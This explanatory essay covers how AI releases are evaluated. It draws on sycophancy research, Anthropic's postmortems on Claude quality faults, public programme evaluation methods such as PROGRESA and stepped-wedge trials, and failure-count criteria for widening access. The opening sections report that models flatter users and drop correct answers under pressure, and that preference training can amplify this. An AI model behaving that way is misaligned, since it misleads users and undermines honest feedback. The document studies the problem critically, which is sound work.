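Later research supports the worry about ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The researchers then had 398 people each use one version, either to discuss political questions or to get feedback on emails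 they had written.

Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly, but each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a modest difference. The accuracy scores came from a separate test, so participants weren't necessarily rating wrong answers. Still, a developer choosing by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had little reason to reject the least accurate one. Another study, published in Science and summarised in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, found that 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right.

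Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked it through the training of fully open models and found that it appeared mainly before any training on human preferences, while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

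These results are compatible with ratings making the problem worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. A model can therefore become sycophantic early, and a badly chosen reward can then make it more so. That would fit GPT-4o, which Altman thought was already too flattering before the update that OpenAI says introduced the thumbs reward. Removing that reward was therefore unlikely to eliminate the sycophancy.

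### When users were right and the tests were wrong

In August 2025, users started reporting that Claude had got worse. They were right, although Anthropic's tests did not show the decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
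| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models |

A fault that affects a small percentage of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during a routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of hitting the fault at least once, assuming the requests are independent. They weren't fully independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

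Anthropic says its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and could still finish a test correctly. The test results were also noisy. If a fault cut the success rate from 80% to 40% for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would fall by about 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for a test of 1,000 tasks. Anthropic normally released changes to small canary groups first, but that didn't prevent the faults.

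Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. Most users would probably want to keep this protection, and a button that lets them submit a bad conversation avoids some of the delay.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, and so exposed the compiler bug, which the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. That was sensible, since an unnecessary rollback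 would do little harm compared with leaving the bug in place.

Anthropic also announced one repair too early. By 9 September, it had posted a notice that the fault affecting Sonnet 4 since 5 August was resolved (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). According to the postmortem, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's cloud service until 18 September.

Anthropic responded by developing tests that were better at distinguishing working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

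### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026:

- **Less reasoning:** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because users had complained about long delays. Users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
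- **Lost reasoning:** On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter answers:** On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

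Anthropic's staff and tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change had hidden the reasoning bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and many staff were using a different build from the public one. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied users were largely to blame. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to the article. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been transparent.

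These faults were in the software around the model, so they don't show that Anthropic broke its 2025 promises. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its servers were unaffected. But almost seven weeks passed between the first harmful change and the last fix, so better server tests had not solved the wider problem of responding to complaints. Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promises gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which it watches a change before going further.

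### Which feedback to trust

OpenAI trusted user ratings over its expert testers, who turned out to be right. At Anthropic, the tests were misleading and users' complaints were correct. User feedback was more reliable in the second case mainly because the faults were easier to recognise. Anyone can see that a Thai word doesn't belong in an English answer, and a programmer soon notices that an agent has forgotten its plan. Undeserved praise is much harder to recognise, particularly when it is pleasant to read.

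The form of feedback also matters, because a thumbs-up gives no reason for the approval, while a written complaint usually describes something the developer can check. In the GPT-4o case, users' written complaints helped expose the flattery within two days, although their ratings had helped the model pass its A/B test. Complaints are less reliable for choosing a fix, as Anthropic found when it cut Claude Code's reasoning to reduce delays.

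One safer way to use feedback is to turn complaints into test cases and have someone check the answers independently. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations users had flagged for factual errors and found 37.3% fewer inaccuracies. A model can't improve its score on such a test just by pleasing users, but the test leaves out errors that users never noticed.

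### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to expert testers' judgments. It said problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception or personality could block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

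OpenAI has since measured flattery in GPT-5, and there is good evidence that the company discloses more about small updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), for example, is a separate safety report on a mid-cycle update to ChatGPT. The company also published the October Luna update's higher error rates, although Infobae notes that they appeared only in a chart, without exact figures. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether expert testers now have more influence, because those decisions happen inside the company.

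The Luna update also casts some doubt on how strictly OpenAI applies its promise about blocking launches, because OpenAI released it despite higher factual error rates. OpenAI may have judged the increase acceptable, since the new version still made fewer errors than the model from August. But its release note gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't weigh the improvement against the additional errors.

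Flattery also remains common in some kinds of conversation. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers to moral questions and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The Claude model's rate was 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions, so a developer that tested only factual subjects could conclude it had solved the problem.

Commercial pressure may make it hard to limit flattery. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

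## Measuring effects on people with the methods of public programme evaluation

A developer can know how often its model fails and how much users like it without knowing whether the model helps them. Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework chatbot that rarely makes mistakes. Pupils use it every evening, and their maths marks go up over the year. But the marks might have gone up anyway, because the pupils had another year of lessons. They might have gone up more if the pupils had struggled through the homework by themselves.

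Governments have the same problem when they want to know whether a job-training scheme or a cash benefit works. Many public programmes reach people in phases, as AI systems do in a staged release. Evaluators can estimate what would have happened without the programme by observing the people still waiting for it.

### The parts of a programme evaluation

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, applies the Magenta Book, the government's general evaluation manual, to AI in public services. Evaluation under the guidance starts with a theory of change, a written account of how a programme should produce its results, what that depends on and what could go wrong.

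For the homework chatbot, the theory might be that pupils get hints, so they attempt more problems, understand more and do better in exams taken without the chatbot. Any step could fail. For example, if pupils ask for answers instead of hints, they will hand in more homework while practising less. An evaluator who has written down the steps will know to count problems attempted as well as homework handed in. The guidance also suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting where staff imagine the project has failed and propose reasons why.

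The evaluator then needs a baseline of marks and study habits from before the chatbot is introduced. According to the guidance, a baseline is harder to establish when AI takes over work that people judge subjectively, or does something nobody did before. For example, a department that wants to know whether AI improves its summaries of long documents has to decide how to score a summary, and score some written by its staff, before anyone uses the tool.

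The hardest part is the counterfactual. Skoufias (2005), in *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico*, puts the problem in symbols. Let Y1 be a pupil's mark with the chatbot and Y0 the same pupil's mark without it. The effect on that pupil is Y1 − Y0, but nobody can observe both. Evaluators therefore estimate an average:

average effect on users = average Y1 among users − average Y0 among the same users

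The school can measure the first average. It has to estimate the second from other pupils, or from the same pupils at another time. Suppose average marks rise from 50 to 58 in schools that have the chatbot, and from 52 to 56 in schools still waiting for it. There are three obvious estimates:

- **Before and after:** marks rose by 8 points in the chatbot schools. This credits the chatbot with everything else that happened that year.
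- **Users against non-users:** the chatbot schools finished 2 points ahead. This ignores the fact that they started 2 points behind.
- **Difference-in-differences:** the chatbot schools gained 4 points more than the waiting schools (8 − 4).

The last estimate is usually the best of the three, but it assumes that the chatbot schools would also have gained 4 points without the chatbot. That might be wrong if keen head teachers volunteered to go first. If the evaluator picks the first schools at random, the assumption is much safer because the two groups differ only by chance.

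Evaluators study delivery as well as effects. If marks don't improve, the school needs to know whether the chatbot failed to teach or whether half the pupils never managed to log in.

### How PROGRESA got a comparison group from its waiting list

In 1997, Mexico's government launched PROGRESA, which paid cash to mothers in very poor rural households if their children attended school at least 85% of the time and the family kept its clinic appointments. Because budgets were annual and officials had to check that each remote locality had a suitable school and clinic, the programme expanded in 11 phases, from 3,369 localities in August 1997 to 72,345 by early 2000.

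PROGRESA's staff used these phases to set up an experiment with 506 localities, of which 320 got the programme early and 186 had to wait. Interviewers surveyed about 24,000 households across both groups, in two rounds before payments began in July 1998 and three more by November 1999, after which the waiting localities joined. Skoufias, who led the evaluation for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), argues that this didn't deprive anyone of benefits for the sake of research, since the government could not have covered every household at once.

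The evaluation found that enrolment in secondary school rose by more than 20% for girls and 10% for boys. Children aged one to five were ill 12% less often. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, summarises a later analysis in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Evaluate the Impact of PROGRESA*. That analysis found that enrolment rose by 14 percentage points for boys aged 14. It found no effect for 10-year-olds, because nearly all of them were already in school. In a simulation by the same researchers, moving the money from primary pupils to older ones almost doubled the effect on older boys' enrolment at no extra cost.

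However, the programme had no measurable effect on test scores. An evaluator who had looked only at enrolment would have missed this. AI developers could make the same mistake by counting how many people use a tutoring system without checking whether they learn from it.

A new party won power in 2000 and kept the programme under another name. Skoufias attributes this decision partly to the evidence. He had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government also changed the design in ways that fit his findings, such as by extending the payments to high school pupils.

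The experiment had one weakness. Officials drew the 320 early localities at random from 4,546 due to join in phase 2, but drew the 186 waiting ones from a separate pool of 1,850 due to join later. The early localities could therefore have differed from the waiting ones in whatever determined their phase, such as having a better clinic. IFPRI joined more than a year after the selection, so it could only check afterwards whether the groups matched. It helps that in January 1996, before the programme existed, people in both groups visited clinics equally often on average.

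Mexico later used a similar approach for Seguro Popular, a health insurance programme for about 50 million uninsured people. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) describes how researchers paired similar areas, then randomly chose one from each pair to get the programme first. When there are few areas, pairing makes it less likely that the two groups will differ substantially by chance. An AI developer with 20 early partners could do the same by pairing hospitals with hospitals and banks with banks.

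### Stepped-wedge trials

PROGRESA's experiment had two groups. A stepped-wedge trial often has more groups, which switch to the new programme at different times, in random order, until all of them have it. In the invented example below, three groups of doctors get an AI note-taker, and the figures are minutes of paperwork per day. The note-taker saves 10 minutes a day. Paperwork also falls by 5 minutes every two months for everyone, because fewer patients come in as the weather improves.

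| Group | January–February | March–April | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 (AI) | 70 (AI) | 65 (AI) |
| B | 90 | 85 | 70 (AI) | 65 (AI) |
| C | 90 | 85 | 80 | 65 (AI) |

An evaluator who reads along group B's row will see paperwork fall from 85 minutes to 70 when the note-taker arrives, and will overestimate its effect by 5 minutes. Reading down the March–April column gives the correct effect of 10 minutes, because group A's 75 minutes and the other groups' 85 come from the same season. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, call the first comparison horizontal and the second vertical. Most analyses combine the two and adjust for time, but the researchers recommend relying mainly on periods when some groups have switched and others haven't. In the example, that excludes July and August.

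Hargreaves and colleagues also discuss when such a trial is ethical. If researchers delay something mainly to measure its effect, they need to be genuinely unsure whether it works. Otherwise they are making people wait for a benefit they already believe in. If the rollout has to be gradual for other reasons, a stepped-wedge trial is a good way to learn from it. This is often true of staged releases, because developers already limit access for safety or because they lack computing capacity. Randomising the order of access then does no harm, unless some users, such as hospitals under attack, have a strong claim to go first.

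The design is bad at finding slow effects. In the example, the longest comparison is between group A, after four months with the note-taker, and group C, which has not yet started. If doctors gradually stopped checking notes carefully and the errors appeared only after a year, this trial would miss them.

### Three rollouts of AI note-takers

Hospitals have recently introduced AI note-takers, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They have rolled these tools out in several ways, and the method largely determines what they can learn about the tools' effects.

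*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and preparation of a stepped-wedge trial run by UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system. The trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians in eight specialties to three waves over 24 weeks. Its main measure was a survey of clinicians' wellbeing that the hospital system already used, so the researchers could calculate the sample size they needed from the 2023 answers of 1,091 staff.

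Before the trial, 20 clinicians tried the software for about three and a half months. They used it for about 65% of eligible notes, and the time they spent on notes fell by 0.35 hours a day between the first two weeks and the last two. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect quieter clinics, but it suggests that clinicians weren't struggling more as the weeks went on.

The most useful discovery in this period was a problem with delivery, not with the AI. Reviewers who read the records of 797 visits found that the accuracy of recorded diagnoses had dropped from 79% to 35%. Staff had caused the drop by simplifying the note template and removing a list that reminded clinicians which diagnoses to document. After they restored the list and retrained people, accuracy rose to 80%. If the hospital had started the trial with the faulty template and measured only the effects of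 AI note-taking, it might have concluded that the AI made medical records less accurate.

UW Health had also built an automatic monitor, which compared changes among clinicians who had the AI with changes among those who didn't. When the template fault appeared, all three of the monitor's measures got worse. But there were so few clinicians that the margin of error for each included zero, so no one could have told from the monitor alone whether the changes were due to the fault or to chance.

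According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Stanford's emergency department gave doctors access to the tool in stages but let them choose at each visit whether to use it. The researchers compared visits where doctors used the tool with all other visits, including those where the same doctors chose to write their own notes. If simple cases take 5 minutes to write up and complicated ones take 15, and doctors use the tool only for the simple ones, it will appear to save 10 minutes per visit even if it saves no time. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as how ill the patient was, but not for a doctor's unrecorded feeling that a patient would be easy.

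*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes another health system, which switched on a note-taker for thousands of clinicians on a single date. A simultaneous launch is a good way to learn about technical support and adoption, which the researchers studied. But it leaves no clinicians waiting for access, so the health system would have to find a comparison group elsewhere to measure the tool's effects.

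### Who recommends these methods for AI

Few writers explicitly compare an AI developer's staged release with a government's phased rollout. Most who apply programme evaluation to AI have in mind an organisation that uses a model to deliver a service. The UK government comes closest to making this comparison. It says in its guidance that the principles of evaluation are the same for AI as for other programmes, and that randomising when people get access might suit a gradual rollout best. It adds that digital tools make this easier, because the organisation can control precisely who has access and when. It also says that few such evaluations of AI existed when the guidance was written.

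Its advice is for departments, not for the companies that make the models, and British institutions divide the work in the same way. According to *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, the government's in-house AI team tests only tools it has built and leaves the most advanced models to the AI Security Institute. This is a sensible division of skills, but there is a risk that one team learns whether an assistant saves civil servants time and the other whether its model is dangerous, while neither studies how the model affects the millions of people who use it at home.

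The best-developed framework comes from international development. The Agency Fund, which finances projects in poor countries, devised its four levels of evaluation, and several partners have since expanded them. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives the current version, based on the work of 30 experts. The *Playbook* reports that technical teams tested products but often overlooked their impact, while economists measured outcomes but sometimes neglected the technology.

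The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies the levels to FarmerChat, an advice service with about 1.6 million users in six countries. The head of Digital Green, which runs FarmerChat, co-wrote the article.

| Level | Question | What FarmerChat has found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI perform as intended? | Further training raised recall of correct crop advice from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one test |
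| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Shortening registration raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | About seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve their lives? | Randomised trials are under way |

The table shows that much can go well before anyone knows whether farmers are better off. The seven-in-ten figure comes from users' own reports of their behaviour. Some would have planted the same crop on a neighbour's advice, and some may have followed wrong advice, since recall on the crop test is still far from perfect. Digital Green accepts that the survey can't replace a trial, but used it to justify paying for one. IFPRI, which evaluated PROGRESA, is one of Digital Green's partners in the trials.

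The framework's supporters disagree somewhat with older evaluation practice on when to evaluate. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* tells funders not to ask for impact evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact* reports Temina Madon of the Agency Fund as saying that many organisations turn to randomised trials before they understand how people experience their product. Skoufias, by contrast, warns against waiting too long. Governments usually decided to evaluate a programme years after it started, when it had reached so many people that nobody could find a reliable comparison group.

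Both are right, and an organisation can avoid both mistakes by deciding the order of access separately from whether to run a full study. It can randomise the order at the start, which is cheap, and collect basic baseline data. It can then skip the expensive surveys if the product proves useless, and it will already have a comparison group if the product is promising.

The playbook also covers studies of delivery, which IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argued for adding to the framework. UW Health's template fault is a good reason to do these studies before measuring effects.

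*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) focuses more on unplanned effects. It separates a model's immediate output from its secondary effects, such as changes in how people work, and its tertiary effects, such as changes in a company's profits. Its six-stage framework starts with asking affected people what worries them and ends with monitoring for changes over time. In one example, teachers worry that they and their pupils will rely too much on a classroom chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into observable behaviour, such as how often people defer to the chatbot's judgement, and design tests around it.

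This is a useful addition to a theory of change, because the people who built the chatbot may not think of the worry themselves. The classroom example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence that the framework catches harms other methods miss. Schwartz and colleagues say the framework needs large and varied groups of people in several settings, which many teams couldn't afford alone.

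*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, instead compares the evaluation of medical AI to the assessment of doctors, who pass exams, practise on actors and then have their work reviewed throughout their careers. This analogy is better than the comparison with public programmes for judging whether each answer is competent, but worse for measuring effects, because a hospital can review a doctor's work for years without learning how that doctor's patients would have done under another doctor.

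### Why a good pilot can become a poor programme

Public programmes and AI releases can both look better in a pilot than they do later. The UK government tells evaluators to ask whether early findings will hold at scale, over time and in other places.

The first users often get more help than later users. At UW Health, professional coders spent 598 hours checking diagnoses by hand during the preparation phase, or about 30 hours for each of the 20 clinicians. At that rate, a hospital with 3,000 clinicians would need 90,000 hours. Afshar and colleagues recognised that manual checking couldn't continue even for the 66 clinicians in the trial, so they built an AI checker. Its overall scores closely tracked those of the coders, but it missed about a third of the individual diagnosis codes they assigned. Problems that staff would have caught in the pilot might therefore be missed later.

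The first users of a system may also be better suited to it than later users. UW Health's trial excluded clinicians who saw fewer than 20 patients a week, had an unsupported phone or refused to give up their human note-takers. These rules are practical, but the trial's result may not apply to the clinicians they excluded.

Other effects change because more people have the programme. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and an AI writing assistant doubles the chance of success for the first 50 who get it, from 10% to 20%. They win 10 jobs, and the other 950 applicants share the remaining 90. When everybody has the assistant, there are still only 100 jobs, so the average chance returns to 10%. Even a perfectly randomised pilot would have shown a large benefit, mostly from jobs that other applicants would otherwise have won.

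PROGRESA also had effects of this kind. As more children went to school, fewer were available for work, and J-PAL reports that children's wages rose by about 6%. Higher wages could have tempted parents to take their children out of school. The researchers found that the payments mattered more to families than the wages did, so the programme still worked. They could see the wage increase because PROGRESA covered whole localities. If the government had randomised individual families within each village, families with and without the payments would have faced the same higher wages.

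The PROGRESA evaluation also had an advantage over most AI pilots. The 320 early localities received the ordinary national programme while it was expanding to thousands of others, so the results didn't depend on a small team giving a few villages special attention. But the evaluation covered only rural localities in seven states, and left out others partly because interviewers might not have been safe there. The government learned much less from it about cities, where the programme expanded later.

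AI releases may do better after the pilot because developers can keep improving the product. The pilot is therefore a poor guide to whether later results will be better or worse.

### Which methods work for a fast-moving AI release

An AI product may change several times during a study, whereas a cash payment stays much the same. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* says that pausing development to test a fixed version isn't always feasible or desirable. The Center for Global Development recommends recording which version each person used, keeping a group without access, and testing one frozen version or a small number of versions.

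Freezing a version lets an evaluator measure that version's effect, but the result may be out of date when it arrives. Freezing can also be unsafe if the developer finds a serious fault and the study requires people to keep using the faulty version. Randomising when people get access can instead measure the effect of access to a changing service. This is often more useful to a school deciding whether to subscribe, since the school will get the updates too. The evaluator still has to record the versions, because the average effect may differ from the effect of each one. For example, if the first version raises marks by 2 points and its replacement raises them by 6, the average may be 4.

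Short studies suit frequently updated products better than long ones do. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a new annex on "Test and Learn", an approach in which officials use social research to adjust a programme repeatedly before they measure its full impact. The UK government similarly suggests running quick studies after each change and repeating the full evaluation if the product or its setting has changed a lot. This is reasonable for effects that appear quickly, but for slow effects, such as losing a skill, only people who have gone without the product for a long time can provide a fair comparison.

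#### When users choose for themselves

Evaluators already have good methods for programmes that people can choose not to use. One is to compare everybody who got early access with everybody who had to wait, whether or not they used the product. This comparison measures the intention-to-treat effect. It avoids the selection problem at Stanford and shows what managers usually want to know, which is what will happen if the organisation offers the tool.

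If everybody already has access, the evaluator can randomise encouragement instead. Suppose a department offers training on its AI assistant to a random half of its staff. Of those offered training, 60% then use the assistant, compared with 35% of the rest. Staff offered training finish an average of 21 cases a week, and the rest finish 20. The offer of training therefore raised output by 1 case a week and use by 25 percentage points. If the training changed output only by getting people to use the assistant, then the assistant raised output by 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4 cases a week, among those who used it because of the training. If the training also taught people to manage their caseload better, that figure is too high.

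Encouragement is probably the most practical method for products that are already public, because nobody has to lose access. But it needs many participants, and it doesn't measure effects on enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway. They may be most at risk of depending on it.

#### When access spreads quickly

PROGRESA's waiting localities went about 16 months without the payments that other localities were getting. GPT-5.6 went from preview to general release in 13 days, and UW Health's trial lasted almost 13 times as long as that. Even when a developer releases a product slowly, people in the waiting group can often use a competitor's.

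Suppose the homework chatbot raises marks by 10 points for pupils who use it. If 70% of the early group use it, and 40% of the waiting group use it or something equally good, the groups' averages will differ by only 3 points. A study needs about 11 times as many pupils to detect a difference of 3 points as reliably as one of 10. The Center for Global Development suggests randomising whole schools or villages so that friends don't share access across groups, but pupils in the waiting group could still download a rival chatbot.

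Phase-in designs therefore work best when an organisation controls access to something people can't easily get elsewhere, such as an AI note-taker connected to medical records. They work poorly for measuring the general effect of chatbots in a country where most people already use one. They can still measure the effect of a single new feature, such as memory, if the developer gives it to a random group first and rivals don't yet offer it.

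When random assignment is impossible, evaluators may be able to use a clear rule for access to estimate effects. If a developer scored applicants for early access and admitted everyone above 70, an evaluator could compare organisations that scored 71 with those that scored 69, because the two groups are probably very similar. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design. It would work for trusted-access programmes only if developers used such scores and stuck to them, and it would provide little evidence about effects on organisations far from the cut-off.

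#### When the developer owns the data

UW Health could run its trial because it had both the usage records a developer normally holds and the results a deployer sees. It bought the licences, decided when each clinician got one, and held the medical records and wellbeing surveys. Deployers like this are in the best position to run phase-in studies, and they can do so even after the developer has released the model to everyone.

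Organisations also need staff who know how to run these evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) describes a team of social researchers, statisticians and economists who take part in every stage of the department's AI projects. A small school or clinic can't maintain such a team, but several could share a study in which each starts using the AI system on a randomly chosen date.

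Nobody has both kinds of data for people who use a chatbot at home. A developer could invite a random sample of users to try a feature early and let independent researchers survey them and a group still waiting for it, with the consent of both groups. The surveys would need to ask about life outside the product, such as how often people see friends, because spending more time with a chatbot could be a benefit or a harm. They would also need many participants, because a study just large enough to detect an average effect needs roughly four times as many people to detect a difference of that size in the effect between two equally large groups, such as teenagers and adults.

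## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw access

At the end of each stage, someone has to decide whether to give more people access to the system. Expansion criteria are the conditions a developer sets beforehand for this decision. A developer that waits until it has the results can choose conditions that those results already meet.

### What usable criteria contain

Usable criteria cover what the developer will measure, what result is good enough, how much evidence is needed, who decides, and what happens if the system falls short. The table gives example criteria for the invented release, in which 20 organisations ran 100,000 sessions.

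| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sessions with a serious failure, such as destroying a customer's data or exposing private information |
| Threshold | The 95% upper bound on the failure rate must be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Minimum sample and period | 100,000 sessions over at least four weeks |
| Named decider | The head of safety, whom only the board can overrule |
| Consequence of failing | Access stays at 20 organisations while staff investigate. Above a second limit, the developer withdraws the model |

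If any part of the decision rule is missing, the developer can more easily avoid an unwelcome result. Without a written definition of a serious failure, staff who count more than the rule allows can decide that the last one was minor. Reviewers should preferably classify failures without knowing the running total. Without a minimum period, the developer can widen access after a good first week, before anyone has found the failures that take longer to notice. If no one is assigned to make the decision, a product team can treat silence as approval. If the rule doesn't set a consequence for missing a threshold, the developer may discuss the result without changing access.

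The threshold should depend on how many failures the developer would accept in the next stage. If that stage is 200 organisations running a total of 50,000 sessions a day, a rate of one serious failure per 10,000 sessions would mean five a day. At the 100 million daily sessions expected after general release, the same rate would mean 10,000 a day, which is far too many. Later stages therefore need stricter thresholds, and their larger samples make it possible to test whether the system meets them.

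### Counting failures

The rule of three gives the upper bound only when nobody has seen a failure. When there have been some, the developer looks for the failure rate at which so few would occur only 5% of the time. If sessions are independent and the expected number of failures is λ, the chance of seeing k or fewer is very nearly:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^k/k!)

The developer finds the λ that makes this 5% and divides it by the number of sessions to get the bound. For four failures, λ is 9.15, so the bound is 9.2 in 100,000. This is under the limit of 10 in 100,000, and the release passes. With five failures, the bound is 10.5 in 100,000, and the release fails.

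| Serious failures | Upper bound if there were 100,000 sessions | Total sessions needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 100,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 in 100,000 | 77,500 |
| 4 | 9.2 in 100,000 | 91,500 |
| 5 | 10.5 in 100,000 | 105,100 |

This rule is good at stopping bad models, but it also stops many acceptable ones. A model that fails at exactly the limit has a 2.9% chance of passing, and one that fails half as often has only a 44% chance. To have a 99.6% chance, a model must fail no more than once per 100,000 sessions on average, a tenth of the limit.

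After five failures, the best estimate of the model's failure rate is therefore 5 in 100,000, half the limit. That doesn't show that the model is too dangerous, but the developer can't be confident enough to widen access, so it should hold access where it is and collect more evidence. To justify withdrawing the model, it should be confident that the rate is above the limit. A model exactly at the limit would produce 16 or more failures just under 5% of the time, so 16 is the threshold for withdrawal at the same level of confidence. Under this version of the rule, the developer widens access after four failures or fewer, holds it after five to 15, and withdraws the model after 16 or more. Some failures are serious enough that the developer should suspend the model the first time one happens, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers.

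The criteria should also specify how many times the developer may hold access by extending the stage. After five failures, the model would pass if it ran about 5,100 more sessions without another. But a developer that can keep extending the stage until the model passes has repeated chances to pass it by luck. If the developer allows itself one extension of 100,000 sessions and judges the combined total, the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit rises from 2.9% to 5.7%. If it changes the model to fix the failures, it should restart the count.

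The limit on the number of failures should also be lower if some go unnoticed. If the organisations notice only half of all serious failures, the release passes only if they report no more than one.

### How clustering changes the verdict

These figures assume independent sessions. With a correlation of 0.01 between sessions in the same organisation, the beta-binomial model put the upper bound at about 4 in 10,000 even with no failures, which would not meet the rule. A developer that did this calculation before the stage would know that 20 organisations were too few to justify widening access, and could recruit more.

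A correlation of 0.01 is high for such a rare failure, but a much lower one would still matter. Under the same model, four failures become too many to pass once the correlation reaches about 0.00007. The developer would find roughly that correlation if half the organisations had nearly twice the average failure rate and the other half had hardly any failures, which wouldn't be surprising if some were hospitals and others were law firms.

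The developer should also check where the failures happened. Suppose all four happened at one hospital. If each failure were equally likely to occur at any of the 20 organisations, all four would occur at the same one only once in 8,000 times. The hospital's rate is 4 in 5,000 sessions, eight times the limit, yet the release as a whole passes, and the next stage might admit 50 more hospitals. Better criteria would apply the limit to each kind of organisation as well as to the total, so that the developer could admit more law firms while it investigated the hospital's failures.

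### What developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

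A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time.

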